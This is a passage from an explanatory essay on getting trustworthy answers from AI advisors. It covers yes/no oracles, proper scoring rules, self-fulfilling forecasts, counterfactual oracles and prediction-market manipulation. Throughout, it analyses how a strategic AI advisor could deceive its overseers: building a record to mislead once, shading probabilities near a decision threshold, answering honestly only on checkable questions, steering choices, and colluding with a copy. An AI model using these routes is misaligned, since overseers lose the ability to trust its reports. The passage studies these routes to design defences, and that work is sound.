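| Algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| Science, multiple choice | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Competition mathematics (harder) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
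| Short programs (harder) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Expert questions (harder) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

On the easier tests, the control did almost as well as Opus, except in geometry. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the larger model's knowledge matters more on the harder tests, but even there its answers to Haiku's questions added little. Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 107 by answering its own questions and about 118 with answers from Opus. When Opus also wrote the questions, the total rose to about 141. In that version, however, the ten-bit figure leaves out part of what Haiku received, because Opus's questions are free text and can contain hints.

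The small advantage from Opus's answers may also depend on help that a real advisor wouldn't have. The paper's main text describes Opus as having the correct solution in front of it when it answered, while an appendix describes the main results as using Opus's own solution. In a variant where Opus clearly had only its own solution, Haiku recovered 22.0 per cent of problems on average with Opus's answers and 21.9 per cent with its own. (These averages include problems that Opus couldn't solve either. The variant also allowed the exchange to stop early, which may have lowered both figures.)

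The choice of questions seems to limit performance more than the number of bits does. Two bits are enough to name the right option on a four-option science question, yet ten yes/no answers (ten bits) to Haiku's questions recovered only 40 per cent of those problems. Asking a hundred questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that no series of yes/no questions would give a model the first five decimal places of √17 if it can't work them out itself. In principle, seventeen questions would be enough, since each can halve the 100,000 possibilities, but the model would have to think of searching that way.

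These results measure usefulness. Opus was trying to help in every version, so the experiment doesn't test whether ten yes/no answers protect anyone from a deceptive advisor.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

The transcripts show that in this format an honest advisor can't point out a mistake it isn't asked about. In one algebra problem, Haiku asked about each step of its factorisation, and Opus confirmed them all. The set-up was wrong, but Haiku never asked about it. On programming problems, Haiku often asked about matters such as error handling when the bug was elsewhere.

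The hospital board could fail in the same way. Suppose it asks whether the treatment lowers deaths, and the advisor knows that the treatment does, but also that it reacts badly with a blood thinner that a third of the patients take. Answering "yes" would be truthful but would leave out the drug interaction, which the board most needs to know about. The board could finish by asking whether it has overlooked anything important. If the answer is yes, it can go through a list of topics, such as cost, supply and other drugs, until it finds the problem. This lets an honest advisor warn the board, but only if someone thinks to ask the question.

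A yes/no answer also hides how sure the advisor is. Suppose the board will adopt a treatment only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the treatment works, but the advisor says "yes" whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. If the advisor's probabilities above 50 per cent are evenly spread, the average probability behind a "yes" is 75 per cent, so a board that understood this would always decline. Yet in two out of five "yes" cases, the advisor would be more than 80 per cent sure. If the board has decided on its threshold beforehand, it can solve this by asking whether the probability is at least 80 per cent, which still needs only a yes/no answer.

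The missing reasons are harder to replace. The board can't discuss what its terms mean with a low-bandwidth oracle, as *Contest* acknowledges, and the board may not notice that its question rests on a mistake. But it can use short answers to find evidence written by people. If there are 64 trials of the treatment, six yes/no answers can identify the one the advisor considers most important, and the hospital's pharmacologist can then read it. The advisor can't write the evidence itself this way, though it could still choose a flattering trial.

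### When one wrong bit matters

A wrong answer does no harm if the board would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose the board thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the treatment helps, and that the advisor is right 80 per cent of the time. After a "no", Bayes' rule gives

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

A board that adopts anything more likely than not to help would still adopt it. If the probability had started at 60 per cent, a "no" would lower it to 27 per cent and a "yes" would raise it to 86 per cent, so the one-bit answer would determine the board's decision.

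For such a board, an advisor that is right with probability a changes the decision only when the board's starting belief lies between 1 − a and a. With an accuracy of 80 per cent, that means a belief between 20 and 80 per cent. At 99 per cent it means almost any belief. A more reliable advisor makes fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to decide the outcome. An advisor that wanted to mislead the board once would therefore benefit from a long record of being right. (The calculation assumes that the board weighs a verdict correctly, which people may not do.)

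The damage also depends on how soon anyone discovers the error. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, and the treatment would cut deaths from 20 to 10, as it did in the trials. If the hospital follows a wrong "no", about ten patients die unnecessarily every year, and it can't detect the error from its own records.

Suppose the treatment does nothing for these patients and the advisor wrongly says "yes". The hospital wastes money and patients suffer side effects, but it can detect the error by counting deaths. If it takes 15 or more deaths in the first year as a sign that the treatment has failed, it will judge correctly about nine times in ten, and it can then stop the treatment. The board could similarly expose a wrong "no" by giving some patients the treatment anyway, though it would need a reason to go against advice it had asked for.

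When several answers combine into one, the effect of a wrong answer can also depend on its position. If ten yes/no answers encode a dose from 0 to 1,023 milligrams in binary, an error in the last answer changes the dose by 1 milligram and an error in the first changes it by 512. If the ten answers instead identify one of 1,024 unrelated drugs, any wrong answer gives the patient the wrong drug.

Extra questions can protect against accidental errors. With four more, fourteen in all, the hospital can arrange the questions to detect and correct any single wrong answer, as engineers do with data sent over noisy lines. But if an advisor lies deliberately and gives fourteen answers that all fit the same wrong drug, the check won't detect the lie.

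## Probability answers and how they are scored

A probability shows how sure the advisor is, which a yes/no answer hides. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 for the same event make the same yes/no prediction with very different confidence. With a probability, the hospital board doesn't have to put its threshold into the question, because a cautious board and a bold one can apply different thresholds to the same number.

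The board can also check a probability later, though one outcome proves little. If the advisor gives a treatment a 70 per cent chance of working and it fails, this may be one of the three failures in ten expected at that probability. Over many questions, however, the board can score the advisor's answers and reward it for scoring well.

### Why an honest report scores best

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and one who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

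Suppose the advisor believes that the event has probability q but reports p. The penalty it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The advisor's answer doesn't affect the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the advisor minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is 70 per cent and says so, it expects a penalty of 0.21. If it says 100 per cent instead, it expects a penalty of 0.30.

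Not every sensible-looking penalty works this way. If the board set the penalty as the plain distance between p and y, an advisor that believed 70 per cent would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for saying 70 and only 0.30 for saying 100, so it would always claim to be certain.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write S(p, q) for the expected score of an expert who reports p and believes q, where higher is better. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one. These definitions assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

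The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. An advisor who believes the probability of an event is q and reports p expects a score of q·log(p) + (1 − q)·log(1 − p). This has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) in p and peaks at p = q. Language models learn to predict text by maximising this score.

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes, for which the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the Brier penalty from 0.980 to 0.998, but increases the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9.

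The choice of penalty matters when the advisor chooses an answer as well as a confidence. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, a training method by Damani and colleagues, a model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. If its answer has a chance c of being right and it reports c, its expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², so it should pick the answer most likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a logarithmic penalty would fail. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would be rewarded for being perfectly calibrated but useless.

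### Small lies near a threshold

The Brier score also penalises small lies very little, since misreporting by d adds only d² to the penalty on average. Suppose the board adopts any treatment with at least a 50 per cent chance of working. An advisor that believes the chance is 48 per cent but reports 52 changes the decision for an added penalty of 0.04² = 0.0016, where the worst forecast gets a penalty of 1. If adoption is worth 0.01 to the advisor on the same scale, it gains by reporting 50 per cent even when it believes the chance is only a little over 40 per cent.

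Now suppose the advisor says 52 every time it believes 48, and its beliefs are accurate. The board can catch it by counting how often the event happens when the advisor says 52. Over n questions, luck moves that share by a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To catch the shift four times in five, with a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest advisor, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

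0.04 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (2.8 × 0.5/0.04)² = 35² = 1,225.

That is 1,225 resolved questions on which the advisor gave a probability of 52 percent. A board that made a dozen such decisions a year would need about a century to accumulate that many. Detecting a lie of ten percentage points would take 196 questions.

The harm to the board is small for the same reason. If the board gains 1 from a treatment that works and loses 1 from one that fails, adopting a treatment with a 48 per cent chance of working loses 0.04 on average. After 1,000 shaded decisions, the board would have 480 successes and 520 failures, a net loss of 40, and the advisor would have got all 1,000 adoptions. The advisor has almost total control over close calls, but the board has least to lose on those decisions.

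The board can make shading harder by keeping its threshold secret. An advisor that doesn't know the threshold has to inflate its forecasts over a wide range, or by a large amount, to be confident of crossing it. The board could also change the scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of proper rules that differ in which probabilities they weight most heavily. The Brier score weights the whole range evenly. The Beta(8,8) rule puts most of its weight near 0.5, and penalizes the lie from 48 to 52 about three times as heavily as a Brier rule with the same total weight.

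### Calibrated forecasts that steer

A calibrated advisor can still mislead, because calibration only requires each number to be right on average over the cases that receive it. The prosecutor could be perfectly calibrated and still get his 60 convictions by saying "50 per cent" for each of those 60 defendants, half of whom are guilty, and "0 per cent" for the other 40.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies the general case. A decision maker checks an expert's past forecasts against what happened, and takes new forecasts at face value as long as the expert passes this check. The expert can pass by telling the truth, but other strategies also pass and may benefit the expert more. Finding the expert's best strategy is the same kind of persuasion problem as the prosecutor's.

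The judge had to know the prosecutor's rule and share his view of how many defendants were guilty. A calibration record can replace both requirements. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) does not assume a shared prior and requires only that predictions be unbiased given the action the receiver takes in response. With a single receiver, its algorithm does as well for the sender as Bayesian persuasion would with full knowledge of the prior.

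Real tests also have to tolerate some error, and a sender can exploit that tolerance. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups forecasts into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and how often the event happened, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) analyses what a predictor's owner can gain while keeping this error within a fixed limit. If the judge allows an error of 0.05, the prosecutor can say "50 per cent" for 70 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. The true share is 43 per cent, and a gap of about 7 points on 70 per cent of the cases gives an error of 0.05. He gets ten more convictions than perfect calibration would allow, all of innocent people.

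The Brier score penalises pooling. The prosecutor's perfectly calibrated forecasts average 0.15, when he could have scored 0 by revealing everything. But the judge doesn't know that 0 was possible. She can work out that saying "30 per cent" for everyone would score 0.21, so his record looks good to her.

A standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues use to analyse language models, shows where the 0.15 comes from. The Brier score equals miscalibration, minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. For the prosecutor, this is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21. Full disclosure would have raised resolution to 0.21. Resolution can be low because the forecaster is ignorant or because they are withholding information. To tell which, the judge would need a second forecaster with the same evidence and no interest in convictions.

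### Questions that never resolve

Some forecasts never get a score. A low forecast can prevent its own test, just as a "no" can. If the advisor says 10 per cent and the board rejects the treatment, nobody will find out that the right number was 90. Even asking 1,225 questions wouldn't solve this problem. Other questions resolve too late to be useful, such as whether the treatment shortens lives thirty years from now, and some are so vague that people could argue about the outcome indefinitely.

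Forecasting tests have to leave out questions without a clear outcome. Turtel and colleagues exclude them, and so does *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026). Its questions all end within about six months of the forecast, half of them within 62 days. A good record on such a test is only indirect evidence about a question with no deadline. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), an overview of open problems, lists as its first item whether AI can handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

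An advisor can often tell from a question's wording whether anyone will be able to check its answer. A strategic advisor could forecast honestly when it expects to be scored and distort its other answers. The board's best response is probably to look for checkable questions that bear on the same decision. For example, "Will the trial now running in another hospital report fewer deaths by March?" will have an answer whatever the board does, and an advisor that privately thinks well of the treatment would have to accept a lower expected score to hide that.

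### What people do with the number

A good probability helps only if the decision maker uses it well. A word like "likely" is harder to score than a number, because someone must first decide what probability it means, and the advisor and the board may decide differently.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several experiments on stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because the cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people. In a study by Kim and colleagues, hedged answers lowered users' confidence and made them trust and accept the AI's advice less, even when the AI was right. The hedging didn't make users more accurate. Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people had observed in an AI affected their acceptance of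 its advice more than its stated confidence did.

The certainty an AI displays has some effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

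People may also give too little weight to an AI's reported accuracy, even when it is much higher than their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions with 37.0 per cent accuracy on their own. Their accuracy rose to 49.8 per cent when they were told that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time and were then shown its answers. If the AI performed at its usual level, copying all its answers would have given them a score of about 76 per cent. When explanations were added, accuracy was 48.8 per cent.

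If people underreact like this, an honestly reported probability may not lead to the best decision. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was made people's final decisions more accurate. An advisor could therefore exaggerate for the board's own good. But the exaggeration would sway the board just as much when the advisor was wrong, and a board that later learned of it would have reason to discount every number it received.

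People may not pay attention to what a number measures. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people saw an AI's answers about images with a score for the quality of its explanation. Relabelling the same score as a generic "AI confidence" made almost no difference to their accuracy or to how often they relied on the AI too much. An advisor could probably attach a number for something irrelevant and get much the same response. Li and colleagues warn that users tend to trust calibrated-looking figures more than their reliability warrants.

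### How good current forecasts are

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Metaculus reported a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 that summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

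Comparisons with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, support the same conclusion but are less reliable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Forecasters on this benchmark receive the current market price for some questions, and after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, none had clearly beaten that price by August.

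A board that consults such a system can't rely on its own judgement to spot a bad probability, so the advisor's calibration matters more. Current models differ a lot in calibration. Wang and colleagues had models research 287 yes/no questions using only information published before July 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110 respectively. With about 29 questions in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average error of up to about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be very well calibrated on questions like these, while the error for Claude Opus 5.5 is too large for chance to explain. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) also found that four leading models made similar football predictions but differed sharply in calibration.

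Models that are well calibrated on average can still be confidently wrong on single questions. The models in Wang and colleagues' test gave probabilities from 0.72 to 0.99 that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million. The models had found the same industry forecasts, all of which were too high, so comparing their answers wouldn't have revealed the error.

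Training strongly affects calibration. If a model's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, expressing doubt never increases the reward, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will produce overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues instead used proper scoring rules as rewards. They trained copies of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 7,000 questions about news events, with a different rule for each copy, and then tested the copies on 965 new questions.

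| Reward used in training | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.173 |

The logarithmic reward cut calibration error by more than half. In theory, a model scores best under any of the five rules by reporting the probability it believes. The results still differ because training is limited and each rule gives the model a different signal to learn from. Beta(8,8), the rule that penalizes shading near 0.5 most heavily, did worst. A board that chose it to deter one kind of lie might get a less reliable advisor. Turtel and colleagues trained most of the copies only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

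The reward in this experiment depended only on the forecast and the outcome, not on anyone's decision. The improvement was therefore a reduction in honest error. It's also unclear how far this improvement carries over to harder settings. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes another model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions with rewards for accuracy and a good Brier score, and notes that nobody has yet tested it in expert tournaments or with real money at stake.

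## Forecasts that change what they predict, and prediction markets

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but many forecasts do affect it. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A forecast that comes true partly because someone announced it is called self-fulfilling.

Suppose the hospital's advisor announces a probability p that the pharmacy will run out of a drug this month. Wards that hear a high figure stock up, which makes a shortage more likely. If the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.5p after the announcement, the forecast is accurate only when p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

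An advisor that wants a good Brier score won't say that. Its expected penalty is

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p,

which is smallest when p is 0. The advisor therefore announces that there is no chance of a shortage, and the true chance is then 20 per cent.

The penalty is again the squared gap between the report and the true chance q, plus the unpredictability of the outcome, q(1 − q). This time the advisor can change the second term too.

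| Announced probability | True chance | Penalty for the gap | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In this case the false reassurance prevents some shortages, though it leaves the pharmacy unprepared for the rest. But the score doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad. If p were the chance that a clinical trial recruits enough patients, and the same formula applied, the advisor would still say 0, which would halve that chance.

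### How far the best-scoring report can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues analyse the general case, in which the true probabilities are some function f of the forecast p. They count a forecast as honest if f(p) = p, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which a dishonest forecast scores better than the only honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about f, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and best-scoring.

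In the drug example, if the advisor lowers its report from 40 to 39 per cent, the true chance falls to 39.5 per cent. The half-point gap adds only 0.000025 to the penalty, because the rule squares it, but the more predictable outcome reduces the penalty by about 0.001.

For a yes/no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best report p and the true chance is at most L × |p − 0.5|, where L is the most the true chance can move when the forecast moves by one point. In the example, L is 0.5, so the gap can't exceed 25 points, and it is 20. If the true chance were 0.24 + 0.5p, the gap would be 24 points.

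Weaker influence does much less damage. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecast that pulls the chance of an event towards itself with strength α. If the self-consistent forecast is p and α is below 0.5, the best Brier report is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 and 1. If the influence in the drug example were half as strong, with a true chance of 0.3 + 0.25p, the advisor would say 35 per cent and the true chance would be just under 39. In this model the advisor exaggerates, reporting too low a number for unlikely events and too high a number for likely ones. Chan finds the opposite distortion when extreme forecasts make the outcome less predictable, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win.

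For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential scoring rules that guarantee an arbitrarily small error. But a rule steep enough to cut the error in the drug example to one percentage point would penalize a small misreport near 67 per cent about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50 per cent. An AI trained on it might learn to forecast well in one part of the range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

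Honesty isn't always enough either. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so an advisor choosing among the honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer 10 per cent, the forecast that saves the bank, to 90 per cent.

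One remedy is to stop training the advisor on its own influence. The developer holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast towards it, observes the new outcome, and repeats. In the drug example, an advisor that started at 0 would move to 20 per cent, then 30, then 35, and settle at 40. In the bank example, any start below 60 per cent leads to 10 and any start above it leads to 90. The bank's outcome then depends on where training happened to begin, but the advisor isn't choosing that outcome to improve its score.

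Training only on past events has a similar effect, since no forecast can change them. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that this may not be enough. A model trained this way could still learn to choose forecasts by their expected score, and would then exploit its influence once people started acting on its answers.

Chan proposes auditing the forecaster and fining it for misreporting. Fines alone don't restore honesty under a proper scoring rule. If the expected fine equalled the squared distance from 40 per cent, the advisor in the drug example would say 35, and heavier fines would move its answer closer to 40 but never all the way. Chan therefore replaces the score with a flat fee, so that the forecaster gains nothing by changing the outcome and only needs to avoid the fine. But the auditor needs an independent way to tell what the right forecast was, and Chan acknowledges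 that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke earns its reward only when its forecast can't influence anyone. After it answers, a random draw decides, with some small probability, that nobody will ever see the answer. They call this an erasure. An automatic system then records the answer, waits for the outcome and pays the reward. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

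R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn something only in the world where nobody reads the answer, so it does best to report the expected value of F in that world.

A message that persuades its readers to release the oracle earns it no reward, because the reward is already zero by the time anyone reads the message. The operators therefore don't need to keep the answers short, as they do with the low-bandwidth oracle, and can ask many questions at once. This assumes that the automatic scoring system is safe from manipulation.

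The drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody received the advice. Suppose the chance of a drug shortage is 30 per cent if the wards hear no forecast. The oracle predicts 30 per cent, the wards react, and the true chance becomes 35 per cent. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction is erased, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If it is public, a company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of whatever the network predicted. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. Training brought the network's error to zero on erased predictions but not on public ones. Once the network has learned the erased profits perfectly, its public prediction for the most profitable company is too low by 7.5.

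Sometimes the board wants this kind of answer, for instance when it asks how many shortages there will be unless someone acts. For other questions, it would have to work out for itself how people will respond to the forecast.

The hospital must also actually erase some answers, and still try the treatments it asked about without seeing the advice. After an erasure, it can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and base its prediction on people having read the second one's answer. Rare erasures also mean little feedback. If 1 answer in 100 is erased, the hospital needs to ask 10,000 questions to score 100 answers.

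In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) constructs a counterfactual oracle as one case of a broader design in which a system plans inside a deliberately altered model of the world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ask which questions are safe for a low-bandwidth oracle whose answers people always read. They call a question top-answer-preserving if the best answer on the list is the same whether or not the oracle gives any answer. The oracle's answer may change the outcome, as long as it doesn't change which item on the list is best.

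Suppose the oracle names the drug most likely to run out, and scores 1 if that drug does. Without a forecast, the chance is 35 per cent for drug A and 30 per cent for drug B. If naming either drug adds 20 points to its chance, A is still the best answer, with a 55 per cent chance of being right against 50 for B. But if the wards hoard B more readily, so that naming A adds 5 points and naming B adds 25, A would be right 40 per cent of the time and B 55, and the oracle does better by naming B. The question is then unsafe, because the oracle is partly determining the outcome it was supposed to describe. The board can apply this test only if it has some idea of how people will react to each answer.

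### Paying forecasters against each other

A forecast often affects the outcome by influencing the board's decision. The board can allow for this by asking for a forecast for each option, such as how likely each treatment is to work if the hospital adopts it. But the advisor can then influence which treatment the hospital adopts, and it is scored only on its forecast for that treatment.

Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed the problem. Suppose treatment A works with probability 50 per cent and treatment B with probability 25 per cent, and the advisor receives a logarithmic score. If it reports honestly, the board adopts A and the advisor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A's probability is only 20 per cent, the board adopts B, and an honest forecast for B has an expected score of −0.56. Even an advisor with no stake in either treatment therefore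 has a reason to steer the board to the worse one, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the board always adopts the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

Hudson's solution needs at least two forecasters. With two, each one's reward is its own score minus its rival's, so the rewards always add up to zero. For each treatment, the board believes the more favourable forecast.

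Suppose both forecasters understate A, giving it 20 per cent. The board adopts B, and both score the same, so each receives 0. If one of them instead told the truth about A, the board would believe it and adopt A, and the honest forecaster would beat its rival by 0.22 on average, so shared dishonesty is unstable. If both are honest, each again receives 0, and neither gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that would raise the rival's score by the same amount.

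Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the board takes its preferred option and receives honest forecasts about it. Among rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can do this. Forecasters have no incentive to lie about the rejected options, but the scheme may not penalize small errors in those forecasts.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they have different evidence, believing the more favourable forecast tends to mean believing whichever forecaster has erred upwards. The proof also assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. If both wanted the hospital to adopt B, they could both understate A and still score 0, the same as if they had been honest. In the example, either would gain only 0.22 by defecting, which may not be enough to stop two copies of one model with the same hidden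 aim from colluding.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, in which the model could learn to affect the choice of action. With ordinary training, its forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate but its forecasts across all actions got worse, because it steered decisions towards predictable results. The decision maker's gains then levelled off. With zero-sum training, overall accuracy and the decision maker's gains kept rising, and the method could also reduce manipulation that a model had already learned. These models had no goals beyond the score, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when models share hidden aims.

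### How a market produces a probability

A prediction market collects forecasts from many people, some of whom may care what the reader does with the answer. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract trades at 70 cents, people read that as a probability of about 70 per cent.

The economist Robin Hanson devised a version called a market scoring rule, in which traders don't have to find someone to trade with. The market displays a probability, and anyone may change it. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. Suppose the rule is $100 times the logarithmic score, and a trader moves the probability from 50 to 70 per cent. If the event happens, the trader gains 100 × log(0.7/0.5), or about $34. If it doesn't, the trader loses about $51. A trader who believes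 the probability is 70 per cent expects to gain about $8 from this move, and no other move has a higher expected gain.

The next trader starts from 70 per cent and earns money only by improving on it. The sponsor's total bill depends only on the first and last probabilities, because the payments in between cancel out. If the market starts at 50 per cent, the bill can never exceed $69, however many people trade. Someone who trades only once, or last, does best by being honest. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) explains that a trader who can return later may do better by waiting or by bluffing the others first.

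Markets also offer some protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight in the market, the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast. Traders have little reason to try to change the outcome through the price because they can barely move it. The protection is weaker if one trader is rich or has something to gain outside the market.

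### Attempts to move the price

A company that sells a treatment might buy contracts on its success to raise their price and persuade the hospital to adopt the treatment. Under the scoring rule above, if the correct probability is 50 per cent, pushing the price to 55 costs the company 50 cents on average, and pushing it to 90 costs $51. Whoever corrects the price can expect to gain the same amount, so traders have good reason to correct large distortions, but small ones are hardly worth the effort.

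*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which the money a manipulator is willing to lose makes it more profitable to be well informed, so other traders learn more and the price can become more accurate on average. This depends on those traders knowing that a manipulator may be present but being unsure which price the manipulator wants. But Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the more the public trusts market forecasts, the more a rich partisan gains by distorting them.

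Laboratory results are mixed. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. The other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, and the price was as accurate as before. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) added observers who had to make costly decisions based on the market. Their manipulators made prices completely uninformative, and the forecasts of inexperienced observers were then negatively correlated with the truth.

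Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied people who use market prices to make decisions. Each session had eight traders and four managers. One of three states was true, and each half of the traders learned that a different state was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. The managers watched the prices and voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The right policy earned them 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and the status quo earned them 100. In some rounds, two traders would gain 1,000 points if the managers chose a policy that those traders knew was wrong.

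The highest price pointed to the true state in over 90 per cent of rounds without manipulators, in 75 per cent when everyone knew manipulators were present, and in 68 per cent when they were present but the others knew only that there was an even chance of it. Following the market was still worthwhile at 68 per cent accuracy, which earns 144 points on average. But managers often ignored the prices or voted against them, and in rounds with manipulators they earned less than if they had always kept the status quo. Suspicion alone also did harm. When there were no manipulators but managers thought there might be, they gave up 37 per cent of what the right policies could have earned them. A manipulator may therefore be able to stop a reform by making the board doubt the market, without moving the price.

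Outside the laboratory, Rhode and Strumpf (*Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, 2006) made 15 bets on two linked markets for the 2000 US presidential election and found that other traders quickly undid the effects. They also studied past attacks on election markets, including some on Wall Street before 1944, and found similar results. With only 15 bets of their own, though, a lasting effect of moderate size would be hard to detect.

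Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a far larger experiment on Manifold, a platform where traders play for points that they could then convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in the first group, pushed it down by 5 in the second, and left the third alone. The gap between the first two groups began at about 10 percentage points and narrowed to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

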